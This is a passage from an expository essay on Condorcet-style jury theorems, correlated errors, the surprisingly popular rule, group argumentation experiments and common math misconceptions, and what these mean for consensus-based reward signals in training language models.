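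Anything that influences more than one vote in this way is a common cause. Keeping voters apart doesn't remove common causes. This matters for text because two authors who have never heard of each other can make the same mistake when the same thing misleads them both. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, the round numbers are the common cause.

Independence becomes quite plausible if the common causes are also held fixed. Once the evidence, the background theories and the wording of the question are given, only private factors can vary, such as whether one voter slept badly or another misread a figure. But competence then requires each voter to have a better than even chance of being right on this particular question, with this particular evidence. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that no choice of what to hold fixed makes independence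 and competence reasonable together.

If the question is fixed, independence holds but nobody knows whether the voters are competent on it. If the question is drawn at random from a large class, such as all criminal trials, most voters are probably competent on average, but independence fails. If 99 of the first 100 voters turn out to be wrong, the evidence was almost certainly misleading, so the remaining voter is probably wrong too. Under independence, those 99 errors would not change the probability that the last voter is wrong. A careless defence of the theorem justifies competence by considering the whole class and independence by considering a single case, but Dietrich argues that the two justifications cannot be combined.

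For a fixed question, an observer can often see that the evidence points strongly toward one answer and that nearly everyone will therefore choose it. Competence on the question must then be close to 1 or close to 0, but the observer can't tell which without knowing the answer, and knowing the answer would make a vote unnecessary. So if 95% of the texts in a corpus give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, their authors' competence on it is about 0.95 or about 0.05, and counting the texts can't show which.

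Agreement is still some evidence of truth. Dietrich thinks misleading problems are the exception, and if so, an answer that nearly everyone gives is usually right. But this conclusion depends on a belief about how often questions of that type mislead people, and counting more people on the same question doesn't strengthen that belief.

### Easy questions and misleading ones

Suppose voters have a competence of 0.9 on the 80% of questions that are easy and 0.3 on the 20% that are misleading. A single voter is right on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of questions. The majority of an unlimited crowd is right on every easy question and wrong on every misleading one, so it scores 80%, only two percentage points higher. Someone who put 0.78 into Condorcet's formula would instead expect a large crowd to be right almost every time.

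Smaller groups do slightly better. Groups of three are right on 82.1% of questions and groups of five on 82.6%, but accuracy falls to 81.5% with eleven voters and 80.0% with 101. The first few additional voters correct most of the mistakes on easy questions. After that, adding voters mainly makes the group less likely to get a misleading question right by luck.

Dietrich and Spiekermann give a more extreme case, in which each voter has a 99% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 49% chance on the other half. A single voter is right 74% of the time overall, but the majority of a very large crowd is right only 50% of the time. On the difficult questions, each voter does slightly worse than a coin flip, so the majority of a large enough crowd is almost certain to be wrong.

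They also proved a theorem for mixed questions. It requires competence any given amount above one half to be at least as common as competence the same amount below it. For example, 0.7 must occur at least as often as 0.3. When this holds, and votes are independent given the question and its common causes, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones. As groups grow, their accuracy approaches the share of easy questions plus half the share on which competence is exactly one half. The 0.9 and 0.3 example fails the condition because a competence of 0.3 occurs on a fifth of questions and 0.7 never does, so majority accuracy in that example can fall as the group grows.

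The accuracy of a reward based on corpus consensus therefore depends on the share of questions on which the correct answer is the most common one. Better authors raise that share only if they make the correct answer the most common one on some question where it wasn't before. If the average author's competence on the easy questions rose from 0.9 to 0.99, a large crowd would gain nothing. If competence on the misleading questions rose from 0.3 to 0.51, average competence across all questions would rise by only about four points, but a large enough crowd would get every question right.

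All of this assumes equally competent voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls differences in competence the main threat to the claim that larger groups do better. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only about 79% of the time. Adding enough voters could make up the loss if they are independent. A corpus that mixes refereed papers with forum posts has the same problem, and more forum posts will help only if they don't tend to repeat the same mistakes.

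### Counting independent sources

Since sources share causes, it is natural to ask how many independent sources a large collection is worth. For averages, there is an exact answer. Suppose n sources each estimate some quantity, such as the length of a river. Their errors average out to zero over many such questions, each error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors contains n terms of σ², one for each source, and n(n − 1) terms of rσ², from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

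σ² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent sources would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 1,000 sources and a correlation r of 0.2, m is 1,000/200.8, or about 5. With only 100 sources, m is already 4.8, so the other 900 add almost nothing. m never exceeds 1/r, however many sources there are.

The formula covers only noise that varies around the truth. If every source overstates the length of rivers by 10%, the average does too, whatever the value of m. The formula also applies only to averages, not to how often a majority is right. In the example with competences of 0.9 and 0.3, the correlation between two voters' successes is 0.34. (This is the variance of competence across questions, 0.0576, divided by the variance of a single vote, 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716.) By the formula, an unlimited crowd would be equivalent to about three independent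 voters, who with a competence of 0.78 would have a correct majority 88% of the time. The crowd's majority is actually correct 80% of the time.

Voters who are always right on 54% of questions and right 51.8% of the time on the rest also have an average competence of 0.78 and a correlation of 0.34. But the majority of an unlimited crowd of them is right on every question, because their competence is always above one half. Average competence and error correlation therefore don't determine how accurate a majority will be. Its accuracy also depends on whether there are questions on which voters are more likely to choose a wrong answer than the right one.

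Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, credits Krishna Ladha with showing in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion about very large crowds still holds if the average covariance between voters is small enough. (Covariance is correlation before the adjustment for scale.) Pivato extends this to many other voting rules, provided the average covariance shrinks toward zero as the crowd grows. That can happen in a large society where each person is influenced by a few neighbours and nobody is influential everywhere. But a popular textbook or a tempting shortcut affects authors everywhere at once. If every pair of sources has a correlation of 0.2, the average covariance doesn't shrink toward zero as more sources are added.

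More voters can add independent evidence without limit when each one gathers new evidence. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry describes chemists who each run a separate experiment to find out whether a liquid contains some molecule. Each chemist adds new information, while someone who reads about an existing experiment adds only another interpretation of it. The chemists lose their independence if something about the liquid, such as its acidity, spoils every test. Much written text consists of interpretations, so the evidence in a thousand articles about one experiment is limited by what that experiment showed.

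### Who is the voter in a corpus?

Jury theorems assume a set of voters, but a corpus has no obvious equivalent of a voter. Each author, document or copy could count as one vote, and the choice can change which answer wins. Suppose a hundred people independently write about a question and sixty of them are right. One of the mistaken articles is entertaining, and other sites repost it fifty times. The correct answer leads by 60 to 40 if each author gets one vote, but loses by 60 to 90 if each copy does. When a model is trained to predict text, every copy counts unless the developer removes duplicates first.

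In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein compares one kind of empty confirmation to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. The second copy would have contained the same report whether or not the report was accurate. A paraphrase by someone who read the same report adds no more confirmation than a second copy does, but it is harder for a program to detect because it looks like a separate document.

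Counting authors is better, but authors learn from one another. In a 1989 model by Boland, Proschan and Tong, each voter copies a single opinion leader with probability c and otherwise votes independently, with probability p of being right. When the leader is wrong, an ordinary voter is right with probability (1 − c)p. If p = 0.6, this falls below one half when c exceeds one sixth. So if each author follows the standard textbook a fifth of the time, the majority of a huge crowd of authors will almost certainly be wrong whenever the textbook is. Pivato cites a similar result by Dietrich and List, who showed in 2004 that a crowd drawing on a small set of unreliable sources can be no more reliable than those sources.

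Contact between authors can also help. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry notes that discussion makes people's judgments more alike but tends to make each person better informed, and gives the example of a group whose competence rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Similarly, people who have read a published explanation of the bat-and-ball puzzle are no longer independent of each other, but far more of them will answer 5 cents. Discussion before a vote also doesn't violate independence once the common causes are held fixed, because the discussion is itself one of those causes. Discussion can also spread mistakes, and the entry mentions opinion cascades and bad leaders as two ways this happens.

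Dietrich and Spiekermann's model allows no abstentions, but on almost any question, nearly everyone abstains by writing nothing. Those who do write aren't a random sample. They may be experts correcting a misconception or enthusiasts defending it.

Samples from a single language model are the one case in which independence holds exactly, because each sample is a separate random draw once the model and the question are fixed. The model's competence on the question is the probability it gives to the correct answer. If that is 0.3, with 0.7 on one wrong answer, the last row of the table applies, and a majority vote over 101 samples will pick the wrong answer almost every time. Drawing more samples shows more precisely which answer the model is most likely to give, but adds no evidence about which answer is true.

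### When a repeated claim adds evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a way to tell how much a second voice is worth, in a 2001 paper on how a layperson should choose between experts. Suppose that one expert has asserted a claim and a second now asserts it too. The evidence that the second assertion adds depends on the ratio

P(second asserts | first asserts, claim true) / P(second asserts | first asserts, claim false).

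A disciple who repeats everything a guru says will repeat a claim with probability 1 whether it is true or false. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1, so the disciple's agreement adds no evidence, and neither would the agreement of a thousand disciples. A reader who checks a little, and passes on 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones, has a ratio of 1.5, which is weak evidence. But if ten such readers check independently and all pass on a claim, the odds that it is true are multiplied by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58.

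The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objected to the conclusion that the number of people who agree stops mattering once their beliefs depend on one another. A person can rely on an expert while also judging how reliable the expert is and watching for contrary evidence. Such a person's agreement can be some further evidence that the expert is right.

Lackey's point probably applies to a good deal of technical writing. A textbook author who takes a theorem from a paper often works through the proof and has some chance of noticing a gap, so a theorem that appears in twenty textbooks has probably been checked more than once. Such checking helps least with errors that readers share. A reader who finds the subtraction argument as natural as its author did will pass it on about as readily as a correct solution, and the ratio drops back toward 1. Careful readers, though much better than disciples in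 general, would then be no better on the questions where checking matters most. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the common intuition that a single witness may well be mistaken but twenty who agree may not be. Whether that is right depends on what could have led all twenty to say the same false thing.

Goldman later used Condorcet's theorem in a 2010 defence of treating intuitions as evidence in philosophy. Palmira replied in *How to Condorcet a Goldman* that the theorem's original conditions are all unrealistic for intuitions. Intuitions closely resemble the first answer that comes to mind, so the reply is relevant to any judge that learns from what people find plausible.

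### From verdicts to arguments

The voters discussed so far choose among answers, but a reward model for reasoning has to score arguments, and jury theorems apply less well to arguments.

Valid arguments for the same answer split their support, much as the six correct wordings of the bat-and-ball solution did. A score for resembling the most common argument can therefore favour a fallacy even when its answer would lose a vote. Agreement on an answer is also more convincing when people reach it by different routes, because fewer causes could have misled all of them. Rewarding the usual route gradually removes that variety, so later agreement among the trained model's samples is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

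Voting on each step separately avoids some of this but leads to a paradox. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who founded the modern study of the subject in 2002, showed that majority opinions can contradict each other even when each individual's opinions are consistent. Suppose three referees consider a proof that derives a theorem from a lemma.

| | Is the lemma true? | Does the lemma imply the theorem? | Is the theorem true? |
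|---|---|---|---|
| Referee A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Referee B | Yes | No | No |
| Referee C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three referees accept the lemma, two accept the implication, and two reject the theorem, although it follows from the lemma and the implication. A process reward based on majority opinion would give both steps full marks, while an outcome reward based on the same referees would give the theorem zero.

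Longer arguments widen the gap. If ten readers each reject a different step of a ten-step argument, every step has 90% support, but no reader accepts the whole argument. A proof can therefore score high on every step even though every reader rejects it.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry explains that which of the two verdicts to trust depends, roughly, on whether people judge the premises or the conclusion more reliably. For long arguments, there is a good case for voting on each step. Suppose the ten-step argument is correct, and each reader judges each step correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the other steps. Only 35% of readers (0.9 to the tenth power) will accept all ten steps. If readers approve an argument only when they accept every step, a large crowd voting on the whole argument will reject it. The same crowd voting on one step at a time will approve every step and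 so reach the right verdict. Step scores could therefore protect a correct but rare argument that most readers would reject as a whole because they misjudged a step.

The calculation assumes that each reader is more likely to be right than wrong on every step, including the bad steps of bad arguments, which is a stronger requirement than being right about most steps. If 95% of the steps in published proofs are valid, a reader who approves everything is right 95% of the time but never catches an error, and neither does a majority of such readers. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry discusses a related problem with highly specific truths, which people can easily miss even when they judge most claims correctly. The presence of a subtle flaw in one line of a long proof is a truth of this kind.

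Shared errors also tend to occur in a single step, such as the inference to 10 cents in the subtraction argument. If 70% of readers find that inference natural, they will approve the step by the same margin as they would approve the answer. Scoring by steps helps when readers make errors at different steps, but not when most of them accept the same bad inference.

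## Experiments on when human crowds go wrong together

The jury theorems do not determine how often most people prefer the same wrong answer. Psychologists have looked for questions where this happens, and sports betting is one of the clearer cases.

### A mistake that bettors share

Bookmakers handicap the favourite, the stronger team, with a point spread. If the spread is 6.5 points, a bet on the favourite pays only when that team wins by seven or more. A well-set spread gives both sides an even chance of winning the bet.

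In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) had fans wager over $20,000 during an experiment that lasted a whole season of American professional football. The spreads put favourites at a disadvantage, so underdogs were the better bet. The fans still picked favourites more often, even when they knew about the disadvantage.

Simmons explains the mistake in Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*. When people are asked which side to bet on, they first think about the easier question of which team will win. The answer is usually the favourite, and people rarely abandon a first impression. The bat-and-ball puzzle in the 2005 test by Frederick, who also worked on the football study, misleads people in much the same way. Since most bettors start from the same first impression, a larger crowd is no less biased.

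The bias grew over the season, even though the fans saw the results of their bets. Simmons and colleagues found that the fans' predictions were unbiased and more accurate when they estimated how many points one team would win by instead of choosing a side of the spread. The crowd apparently had the relevant knowledge, and whether it made the shared error depended on how the question was worded.

The preference for favourites is easy to reproduce, but it doesn't always lead the majority to the wrong answer. Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2019), in *Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence*, asked 248 people recruited online to predict basketball games against point spreads meant to be fair. The participants chose favourites 64.4% of the time, and most of them backed the favourite in 34 of the 44 games. Favourites beat the spread in 26 of the 44, so the majority was not clearly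 wrong. But the share of people who backed a favourite was not reliably related to whether it beat the spread.

### Seeing other people's estimates

Bettors can share this mistake without copying anyone. Agreement can mislead in a different way when people see one another's answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz and colleagues reported in 2011 that showing people others' estimates narrowed the range of estimates without reducing the group's error. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that this happens because people move toward the more common values, so the estimates in a biased crowd bunch more tightly around the biased value.

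Suppose the true value of some quantity is 100, and people working separately give estimates that average 130, with a standard deviation of 40. Everyone then sees the average and moves halfway toward it. The average stays at 130, but the standard deviation falls to 20. The mean squared error of individual estimates is the squared error of the average plus the variance, so it falls from 30² + 40² = 2,500 to 30² + 20² = 1,300, and the typical individual error falls from 50 to about 36. Each person had a good reason to move, but the crowd's average did not improve. An observer who takes close agreement as a sign of accuracy will now be more confident in the wrong value.

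Influence does not always do harm. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total. Whether influence helped depended on the combination of how concentrated it was in a few people and how the first estimates were distributed. In the example above, the crowd would have become more accurate if people had moved toward someone whose estimate was 105.

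### Confidence follows the common answer

If the people who know the answer are also surer of it, giving confident votes more weight should let a correct minority outvote a wrong majority. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) tested this with students at the University of Haifa. Koriat paired students who had worked alone and, for each question, took the answer of the more confident student, after adjusting for some people being more confident about everything.

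Choosing the more confident answer worked on ordinary questions. Sixty students judged which of two randomly drawn European countries had the larger area. The better member of each pair of students was right 78.4% of the time, and the more confident answer was right 81.4%.

In another study, 80 students judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes had the larger area. Koriat deliberately included items likely to mislead most people. On items that most students got right, the more confident answer was again correct more often than the better student's answer, at 85.9% against 82.5%. On items that most got wrong, the more confident answer was correct only 19.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the better student's answer and 31.9% for the less confident answer.

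The pattern was similar but weaker for general knowledge questions. Koriat reanalysed 41 students' answers to 105 questions, many of them chosen to be deceptive. On the questions that most students got wrong, average confidence was 70.6% among those who chose the wrong answer and 65.9% among those who chose the right one. Picking the more confident answer did slightly worse than the better student on these questions, though the difference was not statistically significant.

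Koriat's explanation is that people judge their certainty by how consistently the considerations that come to mind favour one answer. Suppose people are asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, and 70% of the considerations they commonly have in memory point to Sydney. If each person recalls three at random and goes with the majority, about 78% will answer Sydney. Of those, 44% will have recalled three considerations that all agree, and so will feel sure, compared with only 12.5% of those who answer Canberra. People who give the more common answer will therefore tend to be more confident, even though nobody knows what anyone else said.

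A reward based on a language model's confidence will likewise be higher for the model's usual answer, whether or not that answer is right. Koriat also had 50 students do the line and shape tasks twice, a week apart. The correlation between one person's two sets of decisions was 0.63, compared with 0.02 between two different people. Choosing the more confident of two answers helped less when both came from the same person.

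Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, found the same reversal across 16 experiments. Confidence rose with accuracy on questions that more than half of people got right, and fell as accuracy rose on the others. Most questions in a representative set are of the first kind, because people's beliefs are fairly well adapted to the world. A developer who tests a confidence-based reward on such a set will therefore probably find that it works, even if it makes results worse on every question with a shared error. In *The Psychologist*, Ralph Hertwig commented on the 2012 results and asked whether any cue could show in advance which questions mislead the crowd.

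### The answer that is more popular than predicted

One such cue is what people expect others to say. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule that uses it, and illustrated the rule with the question whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.)

The first step is to ask everyone whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know it is a large and historic city. The second step is to ask everyone what percentage of the others will say yes. Yes voters expect nearly everyone to agree with them. No voters expect to be in the minority, since people who know the capital is Harrisburg can also see why others would guess Philadelphia. The third step is to compare the average prediction with the actual vote. Yes gets fewer votes than people predicted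 and no gets more, so the rule selects no, the "surprisingly popular" answer.

To see why this should work in general, suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know these two percentages but not which case is real. Someone who gives probability q to Philadelphia being the capital will predict a yes vote of 90q + 60(1 − q) percent, which is between 60 and 90 unless q is zero or one. The actual yes vote will therefore be above the average prediction if Philadelphia is the capital and below it if not, whereas majority vote would choose yes in both cases.

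Prelec and colleagues also proved that no method using only votes and confidence can do this reliably. In their proof, they compare the Philadelphia question with a second one, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The table shows their model of how ideally rational people would answer both.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
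| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are the same for both questions, so any rule that uses only those rows must give both questions the same answer and get one wrong. Majority-vote rewards and rewards based on a model's confidence use this kind of information. Better ways of combining votes with confidence can't remove the problem, though these rewards may still be right on most questions.

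Across all 490 items in the experiments, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The gain was largest on American state capitals, where the rule made 48% fewer errors. For those questions, three groups of 51, 32 and 33 people at MIT and Princeton judged whether each state's largest city was its capital.

The rule helped much less on 80 trivia questions answered by 39 online workers, where the reduction was 14%. On most of those questions, the average predicted vote was close to 50%. Comparing the vote with a prediction of 50% is the same as taking the majority answer, so the rule could correct little.

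Prelec and colleagues also asked art professionals and graduate students to price 90 artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only about 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and reasonably leaned toward a low price. Voting then counted this shared knowledge once per voter instead of just once. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when only about a quarter of the votes supported it.

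The rule works only if the people who know the truth foresee the majority's error. Suppose 70% of a group answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle and predict that 95% of people will do the same, while the 30% who correctly answer 5 cents predict that 80% will answer 10 cents. The average prediction for 10 cents is then 90.5%. The actual share is lower, at 70%, so the rule correctly selects 5 cents. If the solvers instead expect everyone to solve the puzzle, the average prediction for 10 cents drops to 66.5%. The actual share of 70% is then higher than predicted, so the rule selects the wrong answer.

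The method can also fail in the other direction. If 5% of people hold a fringe belief and the average prediction is 2%, the belief is surprisingly popular. The theorem rules this out for false beliefs because it assumes people reason correctly from the same model of who would believe what, but real people may be bad at guessing how common a belief is.

The rule requires both people's answers and their predictions of what others would say, but most text gives only the author's answer. Exceptions include articles that explain a common misconception and say how many people hold it. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, adapts the idea to probabilities from a language model, but notes that the theory for crowds does not carry over directly.

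### When one correct argument persuades the rest

In all these methods, people contribute answers, confidence or predictions, but not reasons. Results differ greatly when people can exchange arguments. Laughlin and other psychologists who study group problem-solving describe a pattern called "truth wins", in which a group adopts the correct answer if even one member understands the problem. This pattern applies to what Laughlin calls intellective tasks, where someone can demonstrate the correct answer within a shared system such as arithmetic or logic.

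Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested whether groups do well because of the arguments or because people give in to the most confident member. In one experiment, 42 students in Paris solved the three puzzles from Frederick's test, including the bat and ball. After each puzzle, they read a short printed argument from another participant, which contained no expressions of confidence and came from someone with no special authority. Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases. Nobody switched in the 35 cases where a student with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one.

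A second puzzle produced the same asymmetry. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say it can't be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 39% switched after reading an argument for the right one. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle switched the other way.

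Trouche and colleagues also tested whether the argument for "yes" merely sounded clever. They changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which makes "cannot be determined" correct, and showed people the same arguments. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded by the argument for "yes". The readers were evidently responding to whether the reasoning worked, and not just to how it was phrased.

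Discussion in groups had a larger effect. Working alone, 22% of 87 Swiss students solved the original Linda puzzle, and 63% had the right answer after talking in groups of three to five. In 11 of the 22 groups, at least one member had solved it beforehand, and all 11 groups adopted the correct answer. In five of them, a single student persuaded companions who had all agreed on a wrong answer. The correct student was not always the most confident. A vote before the discussion would have produced the wrong answer in those five groups, and very probably in the class as a whole.

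In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect of the asymmetry can be. Suppose 10% of a population have the right answer, and in each round each person hears an argument from someone chosen at random. Anyone with a wrong answer who hears the correct argument switches with probability 0.4, and nobody switches from right to wrong. The share with the right answer rises to 13.6% after one round and 18.3% after two, and passes one half in the seventh. This is optimistic, since people who have resisted an argument once may resist it again. But it shows how a correct minority can grow when people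 exchange arguments, whereas it would disappear if everyone copied the most common answer.

### Where arguments fail to persuade

Confidence still matters in some groups. Trouche and colleagues discuss a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. When the more confident member was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer. One possible reason is that multiple-choice questions allow lucky guesses, and a person who guessed correctly has no argument to persuade their partner.

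Trouche and colleagues found an exception of their own with 151 French ten-year-olds. On two arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups with at least one correct member adopted the right answer. On a third problem, about a stamp collector's series of purchases and sales, only 8 of 13 such groups did. The children who solved it had sound reasons, but confident classmates with the intuitive wrong answer often prevailed.

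Arguments also fail when listeners lack the concepts needed to assess them. Trouche and colleagues cite a study in which children became less accurate after discussing a problem that depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed. Given what those children knew, the arguments for the wrong answer may have been better. For certain probability problems, arguments for the textbook answer persuade people no more than arguments against it, and experts took a long time to agree on that answer. Discussion leads people to the correct answer when they can recognise a proof once they see it, but many of the questions for which developers lack an answer key, such as how to interpret a contract, don't meet that condition.

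For reward models, these experiments suggest that asking people to compare written arguments is considerably better than counting their answers, but it may not be enough. In one version of the puzzle about Linda, everyone read an argument for each side, much as an annotator compares two solutions. The number of people with the right answer rose from 5 to 26 out of 55, slightly less than half. In two other versions, where people read only an argument against their own answer, about 45% and 59% ended up with the right answer. A reward model trained on such readers' judgments might score either answer higher. Selecting annotators carefully would probably help, and so would letting them discuss the solutions, since discussion raised the share of Swiss students with the right answer to 63%.

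### How written text differs from a laboratory crowd

These experiments cannot show how often the most common answer in a corpus is wrong. Koriat chose many items because they were misleading, and Prelec and colleagues balanced their trivia questions so that majorities in a pilot study were wrong on about half. This is a sensible way to compare rules for combining answers, but misleading questions may be more or less common elsewhere.

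Participants also answer whatever question the experimenter sets, usually from memory and within minutes, whereas authors choose their topics and can look things up. Someone who writes about the government of Pennsylvania is likely to know or check that its capital is Harrisburg, so text on that subject should be more reliable than a poll of students. The advantage is smaller when authors see no reason to check a wrong answer, such as 10 cents for the ball in the bat-and-ball problem.

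Authors also read one another. Some see only a conclusion, like the participants who saw other people's estimates. Others follow an argument and may correct a mistake, as in the experiments by Trouche and colleagues. Counting the texts that reach each conclusion doesn't distinguish these two cases. An author also can't see where a reader stopped following and try another explanation, as someone in a group can, so a printed argument probably persuades fewer people than the same author would in conversation.

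When a participant changes an answer, the experimenter can count only the new one. Authors also revise their answers, sometimes over decades, but a corpus may keep both the old and new editions. Suppose 90 of 100 authors make a mistake and all 90 later publish a correction. Every author now has the right answer, but the corpus contains 90 wrong statements and 100 right ones. A model trained on all of them without regard to date would learn that authors are almost evenly divided on the question.

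## Mathematical errors that many people share

Surveys in mathematics education use the kinds of problem that students meet in class, so they are a better guide to how often people share a mistake than experiments with deliberately misleading questions. On some of these problems, most people give the same wrong answer. On others, the wrong answers vary, or one mistake is common but the correct answer is more common.

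### How common the errors are

*Cognitive Reflection Test* (Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei, 2015) pooled 118 studies that used Frederick's three puzzles, with 44,558 participants in 21 countries. Only 32% of participants solved the bat-and-ball puzzle, according to the breakdown in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*. Nearly everyone who misses it answers 10 cents, so about two in three participants made the same mistake.

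The other two puzzles were somewhat easier. If 5 machines need 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines need to make 100? (The answer is 5 minutes, and 40% got it right; the tempting answer is 100.) And if a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, when did it cover half the lake? (The answer is day 47, and 48% got it right; the tempting answer is 24.)

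These averages combine groups with very different scores, so whether a majority makes the error depends heavily on who is voting. Among the 3,428 people whom Frederick tested, those at MIT solved an average of 2.18 of the three puzzles, or 73%, while those at the University of Toledo solved 0.57, or 19%. Most wrong answers were the tempting ones, so a vote on a typical puzzle would probably come out right at MIT and wrong at Toledo.

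The Monty Hall problem produces even stronger agreement on a mistake. A contestant chooses one of three doors, one hiding a car and the other two hiding goats. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens a different door with a goat behind it and then offers to let the contestant switch to the remaining closed door. Switching wins two times in three, because the first choice is wrong two times in three and the remaining door then hides the car. Most people think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car, and they keep their first choice. Granberg and Brown tested this with American students in 1995.

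In a study published in 1981, Clement, Lochhead and Monk gave engineering students a simpler-looking problem. The students had to write an equation for the statement that a university has six times as many students as professors, using S for the number of students and P for the number of professors. The correct equation is S = 6P. The usual mistake, called the reversal error, is 6S = P. With 10 professors and 60 students, that equation would make 360 equal to 10.

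In 1999, Falkner, Levi and Carpenter reported what American children put in the box in 8 + 4 = □ + 5. The correct answer is 7, because both sides must equal 12. Many children put 12 because they read the equals sign as an instruction to write the result of the sum before it. Others added all the numbers and put 17.

| Problem | Who answered | Correct | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
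| Bat and ball | Participants in 118 studies | 32% | 10 cents, nearly all the rest |
| Monty Hall | 228 students | 13% | Keep the first door, 87% |
| Students and professors | 150 engineering students | 63% | 6S = P, about 25% |
| 8 + 4 = □ + 5 | 145 sixth-graders | 0% | 12, 84% |

A vote would produce the right answer to the students-and-professors problem and wrong answers to the other three. But a small change to a problem can reverse the result. Only 27% of the same students wrote a correct equation when Clement and colleagues told them that for every four people who order cheesecake, five order strudel.

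The reversal error also persists. *Determining the Sources of Error in a Translation from Sentence to Equation* (1983) estimated that at least one college student in three was likely to make it. Its six studies traced the error mainly to rushing, not thinking to check the equation, and not basing the equation on the meaning of the sentence. *The Students–Professors Problem* reports the same error among Danish upper secondary students, so English phrasing alone can't explain it. The paper also reports some types of error that nobody had described before.

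The equals-sign error seems to depend more on teaching. Xiaobao Li and three co-authors reported in 2008 that nearly all the Chinese sixth-graders they tested solved problems of this type, compared with fewer than a third of the Americans. They also found that Chinese teaching materials put more emphasis on the equals sign meaning that two quantities are the same. A corpus that mixes text from several school systems may therefore contain different mistakes, which makes it harder for any one mistake to outnumber the correct answer.

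### Rules rather than slips

A tired pupil who works out 62 − 38 might write 23, 25, 34 or 14. Another tired pupil will probably write something else, so the wrong answers from such slips tend to vary. But pupils who follow the same wrong rule all get the same wrong answer.

Brown and Burton showed in 1978 that many of children's subtraction errors come from faulty rules, which they called bugs. One common bug is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top. On 62 − 38, a pupil with this bug takes 2 from 8 and 3 from 6 and gets 36 instead of 24. They catalogued many bugs and built a computer model that could reproduce a pupil's wrong answers to a whole page of problems by carrying out the same faulty procedure.

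Suppose that in a class of 30, nine pupils subtract correctly, twelve have this bug, and nine make assorted slips. The most common answer to 62 − 38 is then 36, with twelve votes to nine for the correct answer, 24. On 68 − 35, no column requires borrowing, so the bug gives the correct answer, 33, and at least 21 pupils get it right. A teacher who set only problems like 68 − 35 would conclude that the class's majority vote was very reliable. Even a reward based on an answer key would reinforce the faulty rule as readily as the correct one if none of the training problems required borrowing.

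In 1980, Brown and VanLehn proposed repair theory to explain where bugs come from. A pupil who has missed or forgotten part of a procedure gets stuck when a problem requires that part, then improvises a patch and carries on. Pupils who follow the same curriculum tend to get stuck in the same places, and only a few patches come naturally, so many of them invent the same bug without copying from one another. Their errors have a common cause in the sense of the jury theorems.

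When several patches come naturally, pupils give different wrong answers. On 103 − 45, the correct answer is 58. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger gets 142. Another pupil, who knows how to borrow but changes the zero to 9 without taking 1 from the hundreds column, gets 158. The second pupil would solve 62 − 38 correctly, because it contains no zero. Some pupils also switch patches between tests. So a class can give different answers to one problem and nearly all agree on the next, and a single error rate for "subtraction" would be little help in deciding which of its answers to trust.

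Wrong rules can cancel out when they give opposite answers. Steinle and Stacey followed Australian pupils over several years and documented two opposite misconceptions about decimals. Some pupils think the longer decimal is larger, so they judge 4.63 to be more than 4.8 because 63 is more than 8. Others think the shorter decimal is larger, for example because hundredths are smaller than tenths.

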